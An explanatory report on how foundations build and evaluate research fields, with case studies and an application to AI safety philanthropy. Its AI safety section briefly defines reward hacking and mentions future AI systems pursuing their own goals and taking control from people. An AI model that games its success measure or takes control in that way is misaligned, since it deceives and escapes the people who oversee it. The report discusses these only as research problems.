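# How foundations build research fields, and how AI safety funders measure success

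## What does it mean for a foundation to build a field?

Field-building is spending meant to strengthen a whole field, not just one organisation or project within it. A foundation that builds a field pays for people, organisations, training, meetings and research on a problem, usually in the hope that the field will one day sustain itself. American foundations have tried to build fields around smoking, conflict resolution and career-focused high schools. For about ten years, philanthropists have also tried to build the field of AI safety, which covers technical research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI.

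### Grants that follow a plan

Field-building of this kind is a form of strategic philanthropy, in which a funder sets a goal, states how its grants should achieve it, and measures results against that plan. Paul Brest, then president of the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, defended the approach in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* essay *The Power of Theories of Change*. In a later summary on the Science Philanthropy Alliance's website, Brest and Hal Harvey added that a funder needs the capacity to carry out its plan and should check progress along the way as well as at the end.

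The plan rests on a theory of change, a funder's written account of the steps by which its grants should lead to the outcome it wants. Stanford PACS's *Logic Models*, a guide from Stanford University's philanthropy centre, gives the example of a program to prevent teenage pregnancy. Accurate information about sex and contraception should help adolescents make informed decisions. They should then start having sex later and use contraception more, which should reduce unplanned pregnancies. Any step can fail, and an evaluator can check each one. The guide also recommends goals specific enough for an outsider to judge how far the organisation has reached them. "Reducing unplanned pregnancies" meets that standard, but improving the wellbeing of teenage girls is too vague.

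Sean Stannard-Stockton, an adviser to donors whom Brest quotes, disagreed. He argued that a theory of change works when conditions are stable but fails in social change, where last year's lesson may no longer apply. He wanted funders to concentrate on building excellent organisations. Brest conceded that impact is often hard to measure, and that a funder must then rely for a while on how plausible the theory looks. But he thought the theory eventually had to be tested against data. He saw a greater danger in funders trusting their intuitions for too long, particularly once they had committed a lot of money to them.

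### From money to results

Evaluators have standard names for the steps in such a plan. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004) lists them as inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. This section uses a simpler four-step version, with an invented grant to show how the steps differ.

| Step | Meaning | The invented grant |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The money and other resources that go in | $500,000 |
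| Output | What the program directly produces | A ten-week AI safety course for 40 people, and five papers by its students |
| Outcome | What changes afterwards for people or institutions | Two years later, 10 of the 40 work in AI safety |
| Final goal | The change in the world that the funder wants | A lower chance of serious harm from advanced AI |

If the whole grant is charged to the course, the course cost $12,500 per student and $50,000 per person now working in the field. But if six of those ten people would have found such jobs anyway, the grant added four people, at $125,000 each. Evaluators use the term counterfactual impact for the difference between what happened with a grant or program and what would have happened without it. Counting papers is a separate problem, because the total is five whether one of them settles an important question or nobody ever uses any of them. And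 the last row of the table can't be calculated from the four extra researchers.

Timing leads funders to focus on the upper rows. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation expects the first outcomes within one to three years and impact only after about seven to ten, often after the grant has ended. A funder that reports every year will therefore have much more to report about inputs and outputs than about outcomes and impact.

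Definitions of these labels also vary. INTRAC's *Outputs, outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide for evaluators, notes that some definitions count what people learned on a training course as an output, while others count only the course itself. It offers no general solution. In this report, an output is what the program delivers, and an outcome is a later change, such as a new job or a new policy.

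### Fields, and the example of tobacco

In this report, a field is the people and organisations working on a common problem or subject, with shared aims and usually shared knowledge. Definitions in the foundation sector differ slightly. *The Strong Field Framework* (2009), which the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan Group wrote for the James Irvine Foundation, defines a field by a common goal and common approaches to it, and lists the components of a strong field. A later Bridgespan report, *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (Farnham, Nothmann and Daniels, 2020), leaves out common approaches and defines a field by a common problem and, often, a common knowledge base, meaning the research and evidence that its members draw on.

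Farnham and colleagues warn that their definitions cover only social change and exclude academic subjects such as political science. AI safety has features of both. Its members want to change what happens in the world, as anti-smoking campaigners did, but much of what they need to know is still unknown, as in a young science. A framework for social change may not fit the parts of AI safety that resemble a young science.

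The 2009 framework opens with the example of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health foundation that worked against tobacco. In the early 1990s the foundation set out to end tobacco use in the United States, and chose to work on the policies and surroundings that affect smoking. It paid for research, advocacy, coalitions, leadership training, meetings and communications, as well as programs to help people quit. The foundation spent nearly $700 million between 1991 and 2009, according to Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013), a draft case study for the organisation that became AI safety's largest philanthropic funder. Individual grants ranged from $5,000 to $99 million.

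One early part of this spending shows the difference between a larger field and a better-informed one. A $5 million research program funded 22 projects on which government policies reduce smoking. By January 1997 the projects had produced 39 peer-reviewed articles and 54 conference presentations, and about a quarter of the researchers with early grants described themselves as fairly new to the subject. Those are signs of growth, but a count of articles doesn't show whether any of them answered the program's questions. One grantee, Frank Chaloupka of the University of Illinois at Chicago, did answer one by showing that higher cigarette prices reduced smoking among teenagers and young adults. Advocates used that result to argue for higher tobacco taxes.

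Smoking among American adults fell, reaching 19.7 percent in 2007, and smoking bans covered 61 percent of Americans in workplaces by July 2010, up from almost nobody in 1990. It is hard to tell how much of this the foundation caused, because smoking had been declining since the 1960s and the federal government stepped up its own efforts just as the foundation began its work. *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011), an independent evaluation for the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, concluded that nobody could divide the credit fairly among the funders and advocates, and assessed what they had done together. It estimated that tobacco-control policies meant at least 5.3 million fewer smokers in 2010. This estimate covers the effect of the policies, regardless of who got them passed, and the evaluators had commissioned their figures on smokers and deaths from Chaloupka, the former grantee.

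The foundation did have a public number to guide its work, the smoking rate, and AI safety has no equivalent. *Field Building on Multiple Timescales* (Nothmann, Farnham and Slobig, 2026) recounts that about five years into the work, teenage smoking had jumped, and the foundation realised that its policy efforts were not enough. It widened its alliances and helped launch the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a national advocacy group. The foundation could tell from the smoking rate that its plan was falling short, though not who deserved credit for any progress.

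### AI safety and alignment research

Writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky first raised the concerns behind AI safety, arguing that a machine far more capable than people could be catastrophic. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned these concerns into a technical agenda. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. Another was scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system on work that people cannot easily check. The subject now has official standing. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and many others (2026).

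Alignment research is the part of technical AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. In much of this work, researchers train existing models on human feedback, test how they behave in unfamiliar conditions, and study their internal workings.

Philanthropy paid for much of the field's early growth because few others had a reason to. The worst harms would come from systems that nobody had yet built, so no customer would pay to prevent them and no established public agency had the job. Funders still describe the field in these terms. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring post from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), argues that society has built "very little of the commercial, government, and nonprofit infrastructure" it needs for advanced AI. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports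 that the same funder has backed dozens of projects in ten years, and that most of the useful activities it can think of still have no significant project behind them. Both posts are meant to recruit people, which gives the funder a reason to emphasize the gaps.

This diagnosis implies that the field needs more organisations and more people. EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, makes the point openly in announcing its Transformative AI Fund, which is meant to build the field's "absorptive capacity" ahead of an expected rush of philanthropic money. That capacity is worth having if the new organisations know what to work on, and in alignment research it is an open question whether they would.

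### A field without an agreed method

Researchers often call alignment pre-paradigmatic. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, and describes a field whose members do not yet agree on its basic questions, methods and model achievements. Alignment has no shared framework like that of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to compute. Someone trained in complexity theory can recognise a new result as one of a few familiar types and see roughly where it fits. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from Dovetail, a research group working on the theory of agents, uses the label for the absence of generally agreed concepts, theories and methods, but says that people do broadly agree on which phenomena and problems need a paradigm.

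One contributor to *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress*, an online discussion among people interested in alignment, doubted that people who use the word have the same precise meaning in mind, and suspected that most of them had not read Kuhn.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three competing ideals that go by the name of alignment. Under the first, an AI system is aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it. Under the second, a system is misaligned if its use creates or worsens harmful social trends. The third, the original meaning of "AI alignment", concerns future systems that might pursue goals of their own and take control from people.

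These ideals can conflict. Research that makes language models state fewer falsehoods serves the first ideal, and often the second, since the models would spread less misinformation. But someone worried about takeover may object that the same research makes the models more competent, which is dangerous without specific safeguards. So two careful people could understand the same paper correctly and still disagree about whether it moved the field forward. Tobacco funders had an easier problem, because they agreed that less smoking was better.

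Even researchers who share an ideal may be unable to check their results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) contends that alignment research could be mostly correct or mostly incorrect at any given time without anyone being able to tell which. Engineers usually learn of their mistakes when something fails, but an over-optimistic judgement of safety could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. No one has shown that most alignment research is wrong, but if the paper's claim is even partly right, a funder cannot simply wait for bad work to be found out.

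### Growth and progress

A field in this condition could double its people and organisations without settling any questions. Growth here means an increase in a field's money, people, organisations or volume of work. Intellectual progress means a gain in what the field knows or can do, which happens when its members settle questions, correct errors, make predictions that come true, or develop methods that others can use.

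Growth can produce progress, as it did when new money for tobacco research paid for the work on cigarette prices, or it can just produce more papers that nobody can judge. AI safety funders mostly publish figures on growth, such as money committed, people trained and organisations founded, which would look much the same in either case.

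## What parts do the foundation frameworks say a field has?

Funders who want to strengthen a whole field need a list of its parts so they can see which are weak. The Strong Field Framework, which Bridgespan Group published for the James Irvine Foundation in 2009, provides such a list, and later models have revised or borrowed from it.

Irvine wanted more low-income teenagers in California to finish high school on time and then earn a further qualification. It backed an approach called multiple pathways, which combines preparation for college with career education. After about three years of trial grants, Irvine's leaders concluded that the approach would never spread or last without a strong field supporting it. A Bridgespan team based the framework on earlier ones and refined it while interviewing more than 60 people with a stake in multiple pathways.

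### The Strong Field Framework

The framework has five components, each with questions for an assessor to answer.

| Component | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| Shared identity | Do people see themselves as members of the field? Are they clear about its goal, do they collaborate, and do they use common approaches? |
| Standards of practice | Has the field codified its practices? Does it have model programs, good training and ways to check quality? |
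| Knowledge base | How good is the evidence that the core practices work? Do experts study the field, and do people record and share what they know? |
| Leadership and grassroots support | Does the field have influential leaders and exemplary organisations? Do the main groups with a stake in it support it? |
| Funding and supporting policy | Is there enough money to reach the goal? Do government policies help, and do members help to shape them? |

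Bridgespan treated shared identity as the component that binds the other four. It also noted that some fields don't need grassroots support. Conflict resolution, which the Hewlett Foundation funded for more than two decades, succeeded without a broad public following.

To assess a field, the assessor defines it, decides whom to talk to, gathers evidence on each component, and turns the strengths and weaknesses into recommendations. A funder that only wants to set its own priorities can manage with 10 to 15 interviews, covering one to three people from each part of the field. A funder that wants the field's members to share in the plan should hold 25 to 50 interviews and one to three group interviews, and convene an advisory committee of leaders two or three times. Either way, the assessor reads the existing research and seeks out critics as well as supporters.

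Bridgespan advised assessors to start by defining the field as narrowly as they can while still including everyone who feels part of it, to give them the best chance of seeing agreement among its members. It suggested that foster care may be too broad, because people in it disagree too much about goals and approaches. Assessors who follow this advice will find agreement partly because of where they drew the boundary. For example, someone who defined alignment research as the work of people with one shared method would find a strong shared identity but learn little about the subject as a whole.

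### Early learning in Washington State

Bridgespan illustrated the procedure with a hypothetical assessment of early learning in Washington State, which aims to prepare children under five for school and life. Its members identify strongly with the field and agree on the goal, but they disagree about terminology and how "educational" early learning needs to be. The field has models proven at single sites, such as the Perry Preschool approach, but nobody has demonstrated them across a region. Quality varies, and there is no agreed standard.

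The knowledge base ranks among the field's strengths. Many researchers study early learning and have documented its long-term effects well. But the field has few ways to spread their findings, and nobody has shown that the model programs work for particular groups of children. Other problems include parents who don't see the importance of early learning and funding that is fragmented across many sources.

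This leads to three recommendations for the field: explaining early learning to parents, demonstrating the most promising practices with broader populations, and creating a statewide system for rating licensed childcare. All three are ways to spread or standardise something that already works in some places.

Bridgespan gave similar advice in its real assessment of multiple pathways. Researchers had already run randomised studies of nine career academies, an older version of the approach, and found that the academies improved results for students. But the field's members disagreed about terms, and few saw multiple pathways as their main field. Bridgespan's first recommendation was to settle on a precise definition, even if that alienated some of them.

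### The 2020 revision

Eleven years later Farnham and colleagues, also at Bridgespan, studied more than 35 fields and interviewed over 30 leaders. They arrived at a different list of five, which they call observable characteristics:

- The **knowledge base** is the academic and practical research that helps members understand how large a problem is and what stands in their way.
- The **actors** are the people and organisations in the field, ideally of many kinds and in complementary roles.
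- The **field-level agenda** is the set of approaches that members agree to pursue, under a strategy they have written together.
- The **infrastructure** is whatever connects the members and helps them work together, such as meetings, technical assistance and intermediary organisations.
- The **resources** are money and other help, such as introductions to funders.

The list no longer includes standards of practice, and shared identity became something that the actors develop. Supporting policy was also removed, but it returned in another form after 2020, when, according to Bridgespan's *Field Building for Equitable Systems Change*, the consultancy added public-sector systems as a sixth characteristic. Bridgespan's one-page slide *Field Building Characteristics & Actors* describes this characteristic as clarity about the role of government systems, backed by relationships with the people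 who run them.

Farnham and colleagues also describe three phases. In the emerging phase, results are scattered and the field solves only a small fraction of its problem. In the forming phase, better infrastructure and coordination make results more consistent. In the evolving and sustaining phase, the field progresses even faster and can achieve population-wide results and sustain them as conditions change. Fields don't move through the phases on a set timetable, and several have stayed in the first for decades.

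A field's phase should guide which grants a funder makes. In an emerging field, Farnham and colleagues recommend paying for research, leadership development, a wide range of possible solutions, and some coordination. Support for a common agenda and more formal infrastructure comes later. They found several investments that looked sensible but led to no significant results, and suggest that the fields weren't ready for them.

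Because the phases depend on results, they work best where someone can measure how much of the problem remains. AI safety has no such measure, so a funder could see that the field has more meetings and organisations but couldn't use this definition to show that the field had reached the next phase.

### Teen pregnancy, phase by phase

Farnham and colleagues apply the model in most detail to unintended teen pregnancy in the United States. They list the state of each characteristic alongside the outcome. A shortened version follows.

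| | Emerging, before 1996 | Forming, 1996–2015 | Evolving and sustaining, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The pregnancy rate peaks in 1990 at 117 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 19 | The pregnancy rate reaches 43 per 1,000 in 2013, down 63 percent from 1990 | The birth rate reaches 18.8 per 1,000 in 2017, down 70 percent from its 1991 peak |
| Knowledge base | Limited research shows higher rates than in other developed countries | Researchers link the decline to more contraception and later sex, then question the effect of delaying sex | Researchers study gaps between racial groups and unequal access to contraception |
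| Actors | Reproductive health groups, with no shared identity around this problem | Politicians, broadcasters, advocates and service providers join | Groups concerned with race and social mobility join |
| Infrastructure | Whatever the reproductive health groups already have | A new National Campaign convenes members and publishes research | Intermediaries adapt to a changed political climate |
| Resources | Money for reproductive health in general | Mostly philanthropy, with a federal prevention program from 2010 | Federal money becomes less predictable |

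The outcome row can't show that field-building caused the decline. The 63 percent fall is measured from 1990, but the forming phase begins in 1996, when the National Campaign to Prevent Teen and Unplanned Pregnancy started work. Bridgespan (2017) used a similar comparison to announce its research on organisations like the campaign, citing more than 60 births per 1,000 teenagers in 1991 and 22 in 2015. Both comparisons include any decline from before the campaign existed. Farnham and colleagues also mention that researchers are studying changing social norms and the wider economy as possible causes.

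The entry on the knowledge base is more useful as a model for AI safety because it records what researchers found out, including a correction. They first credited both contraception and delayed sex for the decline, but later work cast doubt on the role of delayed sex. A funder could learn from this that programs promoting delay might deserve less money, which it couldn't learn from a count of papers. Writing the entry took someone willing to state what the field now believed and what it had stopped believing, but it didn't require special data.

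### Field catalysts

The National Campaign is what Bridgespan calls a field catalyst, an organisation that tries to move a whole field towards a goal by influencing what others do. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *How Field Catalysts Galvanize Social Change* reports that Bridgespan identified the type in a 2016 survey of 15 fields. Catalysts aim for change across a population, work through other organisations, prioritise getting things done over building consensus, and are "built to win, not to last." In Bridgespan's later framework, they are part of a field's infrastructure.

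The article's main example is the Roll Back Malaria Partnership, founded in 1998. The partnership raised awareness, helped to mobilise money, and passed technical information between the organisations doing the work, but never treated patients or delivered bed nets itself. The article reports that worldwide malaria deaths fell by 75 percent in the ten years from 2005, but doesn't claim that the partnership was mainly responsible.

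That makes a catalyst hard to judge by results. Bridgespan's *How Field Catalysts Contribute to Progress in Their Fields* says that a catalyst's ability to describe its field and spot opportunities is often a better sign of its effectiveness than the field's progress. This is fair to an organisation that controls only a small part of what happens. But in a field with no measure of progress, a funder could reward whichever catalyst describes the field most convincingly.

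### Two related models

*Building to Last* (Lucy Bernholz, Stephanie Linden Seale and Tony Wang, 2009) offers another model, which draws on the MacArthur Foundation's five-year investment in digital media and learning and on other foundations' efforts. *Building a Field* (Cao Yu, Henderson-Frakes and Corral Peña, 2016) compares it with the Strong Field Framework. Both models call for a research base, standards and knowledge sharing. Bernholz and colleagues add that a funder should recognise good opportunities for philanthropy, prioritise people and networks, and develop the infrastructure that networks need.

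The Kresge Foundation's website hosts a shorter guide, Spark Policy Institute's *What It Takes to Build or Bend a Field of Practice*. It is a one-page checklist with four headings: shared knowledge base, standards of practice, network of leaders, and funding and policy. Organisations can also use it to identify where they could act themselves.

| Model | Identity | Knowledge base | Workforce | Infrastructure | Main omissions |
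|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgespan Group, 2009 | A component that binds the others | Evidence that practice works, researchers to study it, ways to share findings | Trained practitioners and influential leaders | Spread across other components | Defined phases, a field-level agenda |
| Farnham and colleagues, 2020 | Part of "actors" | Research on the size of the problem and the barriers to solving it | Varied actors in complementary roles | A characteristic of its own | Standards of practice, and government until the later revision |
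| *Building to Last*, 2009, as Cao Yu and colleagues describe it | No separate principle | A research base and shared knowledge | Priority for actors and networks | Network infrastructure | Any test of whether the research is right |
| Spark Policy Institute | Shared values, under "network of leaders" | Common ideas, evidence that practice works, incentives to share | Training, credentials and leaders from several disciplines | Space for collaboration | Phases, a field-level agenda |

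The models overlap a great deal, but some build on others, so their agreement is weaker evidence for them than if they had been developed independently. Spark Policy Institute lists both *Building to Last* and the Strong Field Framework as references, and repeats some of Bridgespan's wording exactly. Farnham and colleagues also built on the 2009 framework. Few thorough evaluations have tested whether fields that do well on such lists later get better results.

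Bernholz had her own doubts at the time. In blog posts from February 2009, on a page headed *It is not a recession, it is a restructuring*, she observed that reports on fields as different as women's studies and microfinance nearly always recommended infrastructure, intermediaries, networks and standards. She asked whether these recommendations could really depend so little on a field's subject. Two weeks later she concluded that all four probably mattered, but that a funder should test each one against the field's current stage and needs.

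### The trouble with research fields

A research field's subject matter makes more difference than the models allow for. Farnham and colleagues excluded academic subjects and professions such as law and medicine from their definitions, and none of the 36 fields on their published list is an academic discipline. The list includes seatbelt use, marriage equality and polio eradication, where people could recognise success and research was a means of achieving it.

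Farnham and colleagues report that the five characteristics mature at roughly the same rate, but the finding comes from social-change fields, and nobody has shown that it holds for research fields. If it did, a funder could count people and organisations and reasonably assume that knowledge was growing alongside them. In a young research field, a funder needs to check that assumption.

The 2009 framework has no such exclusion, but its idea of a knowledge base is hard to apply to AI alignment. Bridgespan Group lists "credible evidence that practice achieves desired outcomes" first among the marks of a strong knowledge base. To gather that evidence, researchers need a practice settled enough to test and an outcome they agree to measure. The career academies had both, so researchers could compare their students with a control group. Alignment researchers often don't yet know which methods work,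 and those with different ideals of alignment would want different outcomes. Bernholz stated the underlying assumption when she wrote that a body of evidence usually exists by the time anyone starts to discuss field-building.

An assessor who asked alignment researchers the 2009 questions would probably have to leave that first item blank. The other signs of a strong knowledge base are a community of researchers and ways to collect, debate and share what they know. Alignment research could have both even if most of its results were wrong.

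The 2020 definition suits a young field better, since it requires only research on the size of a problem and the barriers to solving it. But Bridgespan now uses "knowledge base" broadly. Nothmann and colleagues include storytelling that shifts how people see an issue among the ways to build one. Their example, an Indonesian foundation's work on early childhood, aims partly to produce evidence for advocacy. That may be useful in a campaign, but an AI safety funder that used the same category could report a successful film about AI risk and a new result in alignment as the same kind of progress.

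In the 2009 framework, researchers study what practitioners do, but in alignment most practitioners are researchers. Hiring a hundred of them would therefore improve the workforce and also appear to improve the knowledge base, before they had produced any findings.

These models may be weakest in their treatment of disagreement. In the Washington illustration, Bridgespan lists disagreement about methods as a weakness, and for multiple pathways it recommended a single definition even if that meant losing some members. Seeking agreement makes sense once good evidence favours an approach. Until then, rival groups may be a field's best protection against a shared mistake, and a funder that pressed them to agree could make the field look stronger but leave it less able to find errors. Farnham and colleagues partly allow for this when they advise funders to back a wide range of solutions in an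 emerging field.

### Why use them anyway?

The frameworks fit the policy side of AI safety well, because people who want governments to regulate AI need allies, an agenda and relationships with officials. Cao Yu and colleagues quote a definition that also covers research, in which a field is a branch of knowledge, policy and practice whose members produce both facts and solutions. Farnham and colleagues point out that one field can be part of another, as bail reform is part of criminal justice reform. A funder could therefore assess AI policy with the frameworks' full list of parts and treat alignment research separately.

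Funders have also used the approach where little was known. When the Heising-Simons Foundation began to invest in early mathematics education more than 15 years ago, it couldn't tell which approaches were ready to spread. Its first grants went to research on how young children learn mathematics and to bringing new people into the field, and it left the spread of particular methods for later (Bridgespan, 2026). That order is sensible for any young field, although progress is easier to test in early mathematics than in alignment, because researchers can check whether children have learned to count.

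A field also doesn't have to agree on everything before a funder starts. *Government Reform Needs a Field* (Healy, 2026) applies Bridgespan's six characteristics to efforts to make American government work better. Healy, who runs Recoding America, a $120 million initiative with a stake in the idea, argues that field-building produces a clearer goal and clearer approaches, so a funder shouldn't demand them at the outset. This answers part of the objection about disagreement. It works less well where members need a discovery to settle their differences, since meetings and a common agenda can't supply one.

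Research fields need most of the things on these lists, such as training, money and places to argue. A review of past fields for Coefficient Giving found that workshops, fellowships and courses often work for young academic subjects. The frameworks are most useful for finding what is missing. A dozen interviews could establish that alignment researchers had nowhere to criticise each other's results, or that most of them relied on one donor, and the interviewer wouldn't need to know whose results were correct. Healy uses a similar test, which is that a strong field wouldn't stall if any one funder left. AI safety funders could apply this test to themselves now.

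## How do foundations check whether a field has become stronger?

A funder that has used one of these frameworks to find a field's weak points will later want to know whether its grants fixed them. Evaluators usually interview the field's members, survey who works with whom, and assess the field against the same framework more than once. In a network survey, each person says which of the others they know or work with, and the evaluator maps the answers. A second survey some years later shows whether people have formed more links.

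*Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change*, a Bridgespan guide by Nothmann, Farnham and colleagues (2026), advises funders to assess a field before they start, because people struggle to describe what it was like ten years earlier.

Knowledge is the hardest component to assess. *Measurement, Evaluation, and Learning* (Farnham, Nothmann et al., 2024) suggests checking whether practitioners and policymakers use and cite the research. This is better than counting papers, though people can also use wrong findings.

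### The Strong Field Project

Cao Yu and colleagues describe a five-year evaluation of the Strong Field Project, which the Blue Shield of California Foundation ran from 2010 to 2014 to strengthen organisations working against domestic violence. The foundation put $15.2 million into the project's main parts: leadership training for three groups of 20 people, grants to help organisations work better, and events to connect them.

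The evaluators, Social Policy Research Associates, helped decide the project's nine intended outcomes before it began. They then interviewed 316 people, collected 169 responses to a survey of the whole field, and assessed 60 leaders before and after their training. They also rated 30 organisations at the start and end of their grants.

The trained leaders took on larger roles. In the third group, the share active in state-level leadership rose from 20 to 63 percent (from about four people to about twelve). Its members had few links with each other at first, but all were connected by the end. However, almost any 20 people would become connected after 18 months in the same program. The evaluators also had no matching before-and-after data for the other two groups.

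Participants said the field had become more diverse, largely because of the project, but the evaluation found limited progress on diversity. A funder that had only interviewed participants would have formed a more favorable view. The project also had trouble getting leaders to shape a shared policy agenda.

Cao Yu and colleagues also report a stronger knowledge base, but the lessons they list are about leadership, fundraising, mergers and organising services. They report no new findings about what prevents domestic violence, although the project's ultimate goal was to prevent and end it. The evaluation had no comparison group, and a foundation officer wrote the article with two of the evaluators. They published the project's shortfalls, which makes the favourable findings easier to believe.

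### Early mathematics

Between 2011 and 2023 the Heising-Simons Foundation made 194 grants, worth about $107 million, to build the field of early mathematics education. In 2023 it worked with Kelefors Education Partners to find out what had changed in the field and how its grants had contributed. Kelefors organised the evaluation around Bridgespan's framework and drew on interviews, a survey of grantees and other data. Nothmann and colleagues report these results:

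| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Grantees who thought early maths had become a higher priority for education research than ten years before | 79 percent |
| Grantees who thought it had become a higher priority for public policy | 59 percent |
| Grantees who thought children were more likely to meet meaningful maths in early-learning settings | 70 percent |
| Articles on early maths in prominent early childhood journals | 50 in the five years before 2012, and 304 from 2018 to 2022 |
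| Fourth-grade maths scores | Largely flat or falling, with a sharp drop after Covid-19 |

The survey respondents had received the foundation's money. The article count came from researchers in a network the foundation had launched, and it shows that the field was publishing much more. Counting articles on another subject in the same journals, such as early reading, would help show how much of the rise was specific to maths. To judge whether knowledge had advanced, an evaluator would have to say what researchers could now tell a teacher that they couldn't have in 2011, and Nothmann and colleagues don't give an example.

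The test scores are also inconclusive, because a child who benefits from a better preschool lesson reaches fourth grade about five years later, and the pandemic disrupted schools in the meantime.

### Contribution and attribution

Nothmann and colleagues advise funders to aim for contribution (showing that they helped, alongside others, to create the conditions for a change) rather than attribution (working out how much of the change one funder caused). They argue that no single funder can claim, or be held responsible for, a change across a whole population. They recommend that funders instead treat changes in the field, such as new sources of money, as intermediate outcomes. They also recommend that funders agree with a group of advisers on the long-term measures and a timeline for them, and help build scorecards that the field can use.

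Contribution is a reasonable standard where many organisations share the work, and the evaluators of the tobacco campaigns also decided that nobody could divide the credit. But it is an easy standard to meet, since almost any funder that spends $107 million on a small field will contribute something. The foundation could have counted a rise in maths scores as a success. Scores didn't rise, and leaders in the field describe its growth as groundwork for later gains. The agreed timeline is therefore the most important part of the advice, because without one a funder can always say that the gains will come later.

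Evaluations of this kind can still produce unwelcome findings. Frontline Solutions evaluated Liberation Ventures, which funds the American movement for reparations, and warned that the funder could become a gatekeeper and overshadow grassroots groups. Liberation Ventures then published a letter explaining which recommendations it would adopt and which it would defer.

### Whitaker and biomedical engineering

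The Whitaker Foundation made its first research grant in 1976 and concentrated on biomedical engineering. Researchers in the field had trouble getting public money. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) regularly rejected proposals that involved a lot of engineering, while the National Science Foundation thought medical proposals belonged with the NIH.

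In 1991 Whitaker's governing committee decided to spend the whole endowment and close in 2006 (Bloom, 2005, *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell*). The foundation raised its spending from $14 million to $60–70 million a year, according to The Scientist's *Whitaker Uses Endowment to Advance Healing*. It paid for young faculty members' research, graduate fellowships, new courses, new departments and 13 buildings.

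Few foundations test whether a field can last without them, but Whitaker did so by closing, and biomedical engineering lasted. *Fifty Years of Biomedical Engineering Undergraduate Education* (Linsenmeier and Saterbak, 2020) counted 118 accredited undergraduate programs in the United States 14 years after the closure, though the number seemed to be levelling off. The table shows the paper's findings alongside Philanthropy Roundtable's figures for the foundation's achievements.

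| Figure | What it shows about size | What it shows about knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Departments rose from 22 in the early 1990s to 80 | Universities made a lasting commitment to the subject | Nothing directly |
| Grants launched 1,500 careers | More people worked in the field, though some might have entered anyway | Nothing directly |
| Grantees invented more than 200 significant products and obtained 278 patents | The field produced a lot | Some of it, because doctors can find out whether a device works |
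| Programs share a core of material that differs from what other engineers learn | Nothing directly | Teachers largely agree on what a student should know |

The shared core is the most interesting of these for a field that lacks a common method. A shared curriculum can contain errors, but it means that specialists at many universities have settled on similar foundations. The patents, fewer than one for every five careers, are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many the same engineers would have obtained with other funding.

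Philanthropy Roundtable claims that the Whitaker Foundation "essentially invented" biomedical engineering as a discipline of its own. But in a 2004 slide presentation, *BME education after Whitaker*, the foundation's president attributed the field's growth to new technology, better understanding of biology and student interest, as well as to the foundation. Linsenmeier and Saterbak also credit other agencies, including a new federal institute for bioengineering.

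The slides also include a rough estimate of counterfactual impact, based on predictions of what would happen when each type of grant ended. The president expected excellent graduate students to find other support and new educational programs to grow more slowly, which might be a good thing. The president also expected young faculty members to miss the research grants most. If these predictions were right, the 400 or so fellowships added fewer people to the field than their number suggests, and the research grants probably made more difference.

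Some grantees agreed about the research grants. Darrell Irvine, who received one of the last grants, told Bloom that the National Institutes of Health would have been extremely unlikely to fund his early work. The foundation could have checked such accounts by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a grant.

### Sloan and the microbes in buildings

In 2004, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began to fund research on the microbes that live in homes, vehicles, water systems and other places people build. The foundation's *Microbiology of the Built Environment* page lists the program's goals, which include new knowledge, shared research protocols, dedicated federal funding and a research community that would outlast the program. Sloan spent $51 million over about 15 years.

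In *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding* (2019), Hicks, Coil and colleagues tested whether a community had formed. They identified 307 publications the program had funded, then collected earlier and later papers by the people who wrote them. For comparison, they chose 698 researchers who published often in the same journals but had written none of the program's papers. They linked any two researchers who had written a paper together and followed the two networks from 1999 to 2018.

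Both groups became better connected, but the funded group did so faster and more thoroughly. By 2012, about 10 percent of possible pairs in the funded group had written together, while the figure for the comparison group stayed below about 2.5 percent. The funded network was also heading towards fewer than five separate clusters, while the comparison network settled at 15 to 20.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the groups. Everyone in the funded group had written at least one of the program's papers, most of which had several authors, and coauthors count as linked. Members of the comparison group only had to have published in the same journals, so some of them worked on unrelated subjects. Papers with many authors widen the gap further, since one paper with 50 authors in the network can link 1,225 pairs of people.

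Hicks and colleagues conclude that the community came together between 2008 and 2010, but the number of new research grants started to rise quickly only in 2011. Perhaps the small early grants were mostly responsible, or perhaps these researchers were already finding each other. The study can't show which. Its comparison group was imperfect, but only one of the four earlier network studies of research funding programs that Hicks and colleagues discuss had a comparison group at all.

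Sloan had particularly wanted microbiologists to work with specialists in buildings. Hicks and colleagues asked 80 funded researchers how they divided their work between the two subjects, but only 30 replied, and the team found no reliable way to classify the rest. In microBEnet's *Network analysis of the Sloan-funded MoBE program publications* (2019), Coil wrote that they had nevertheless seen many more such collaborations. The team wasn't independent of Sloan, whose records show a 2017 grant of $784,007 to Jonathan Eisen, one of the study's authors, to run the microBEnet website.

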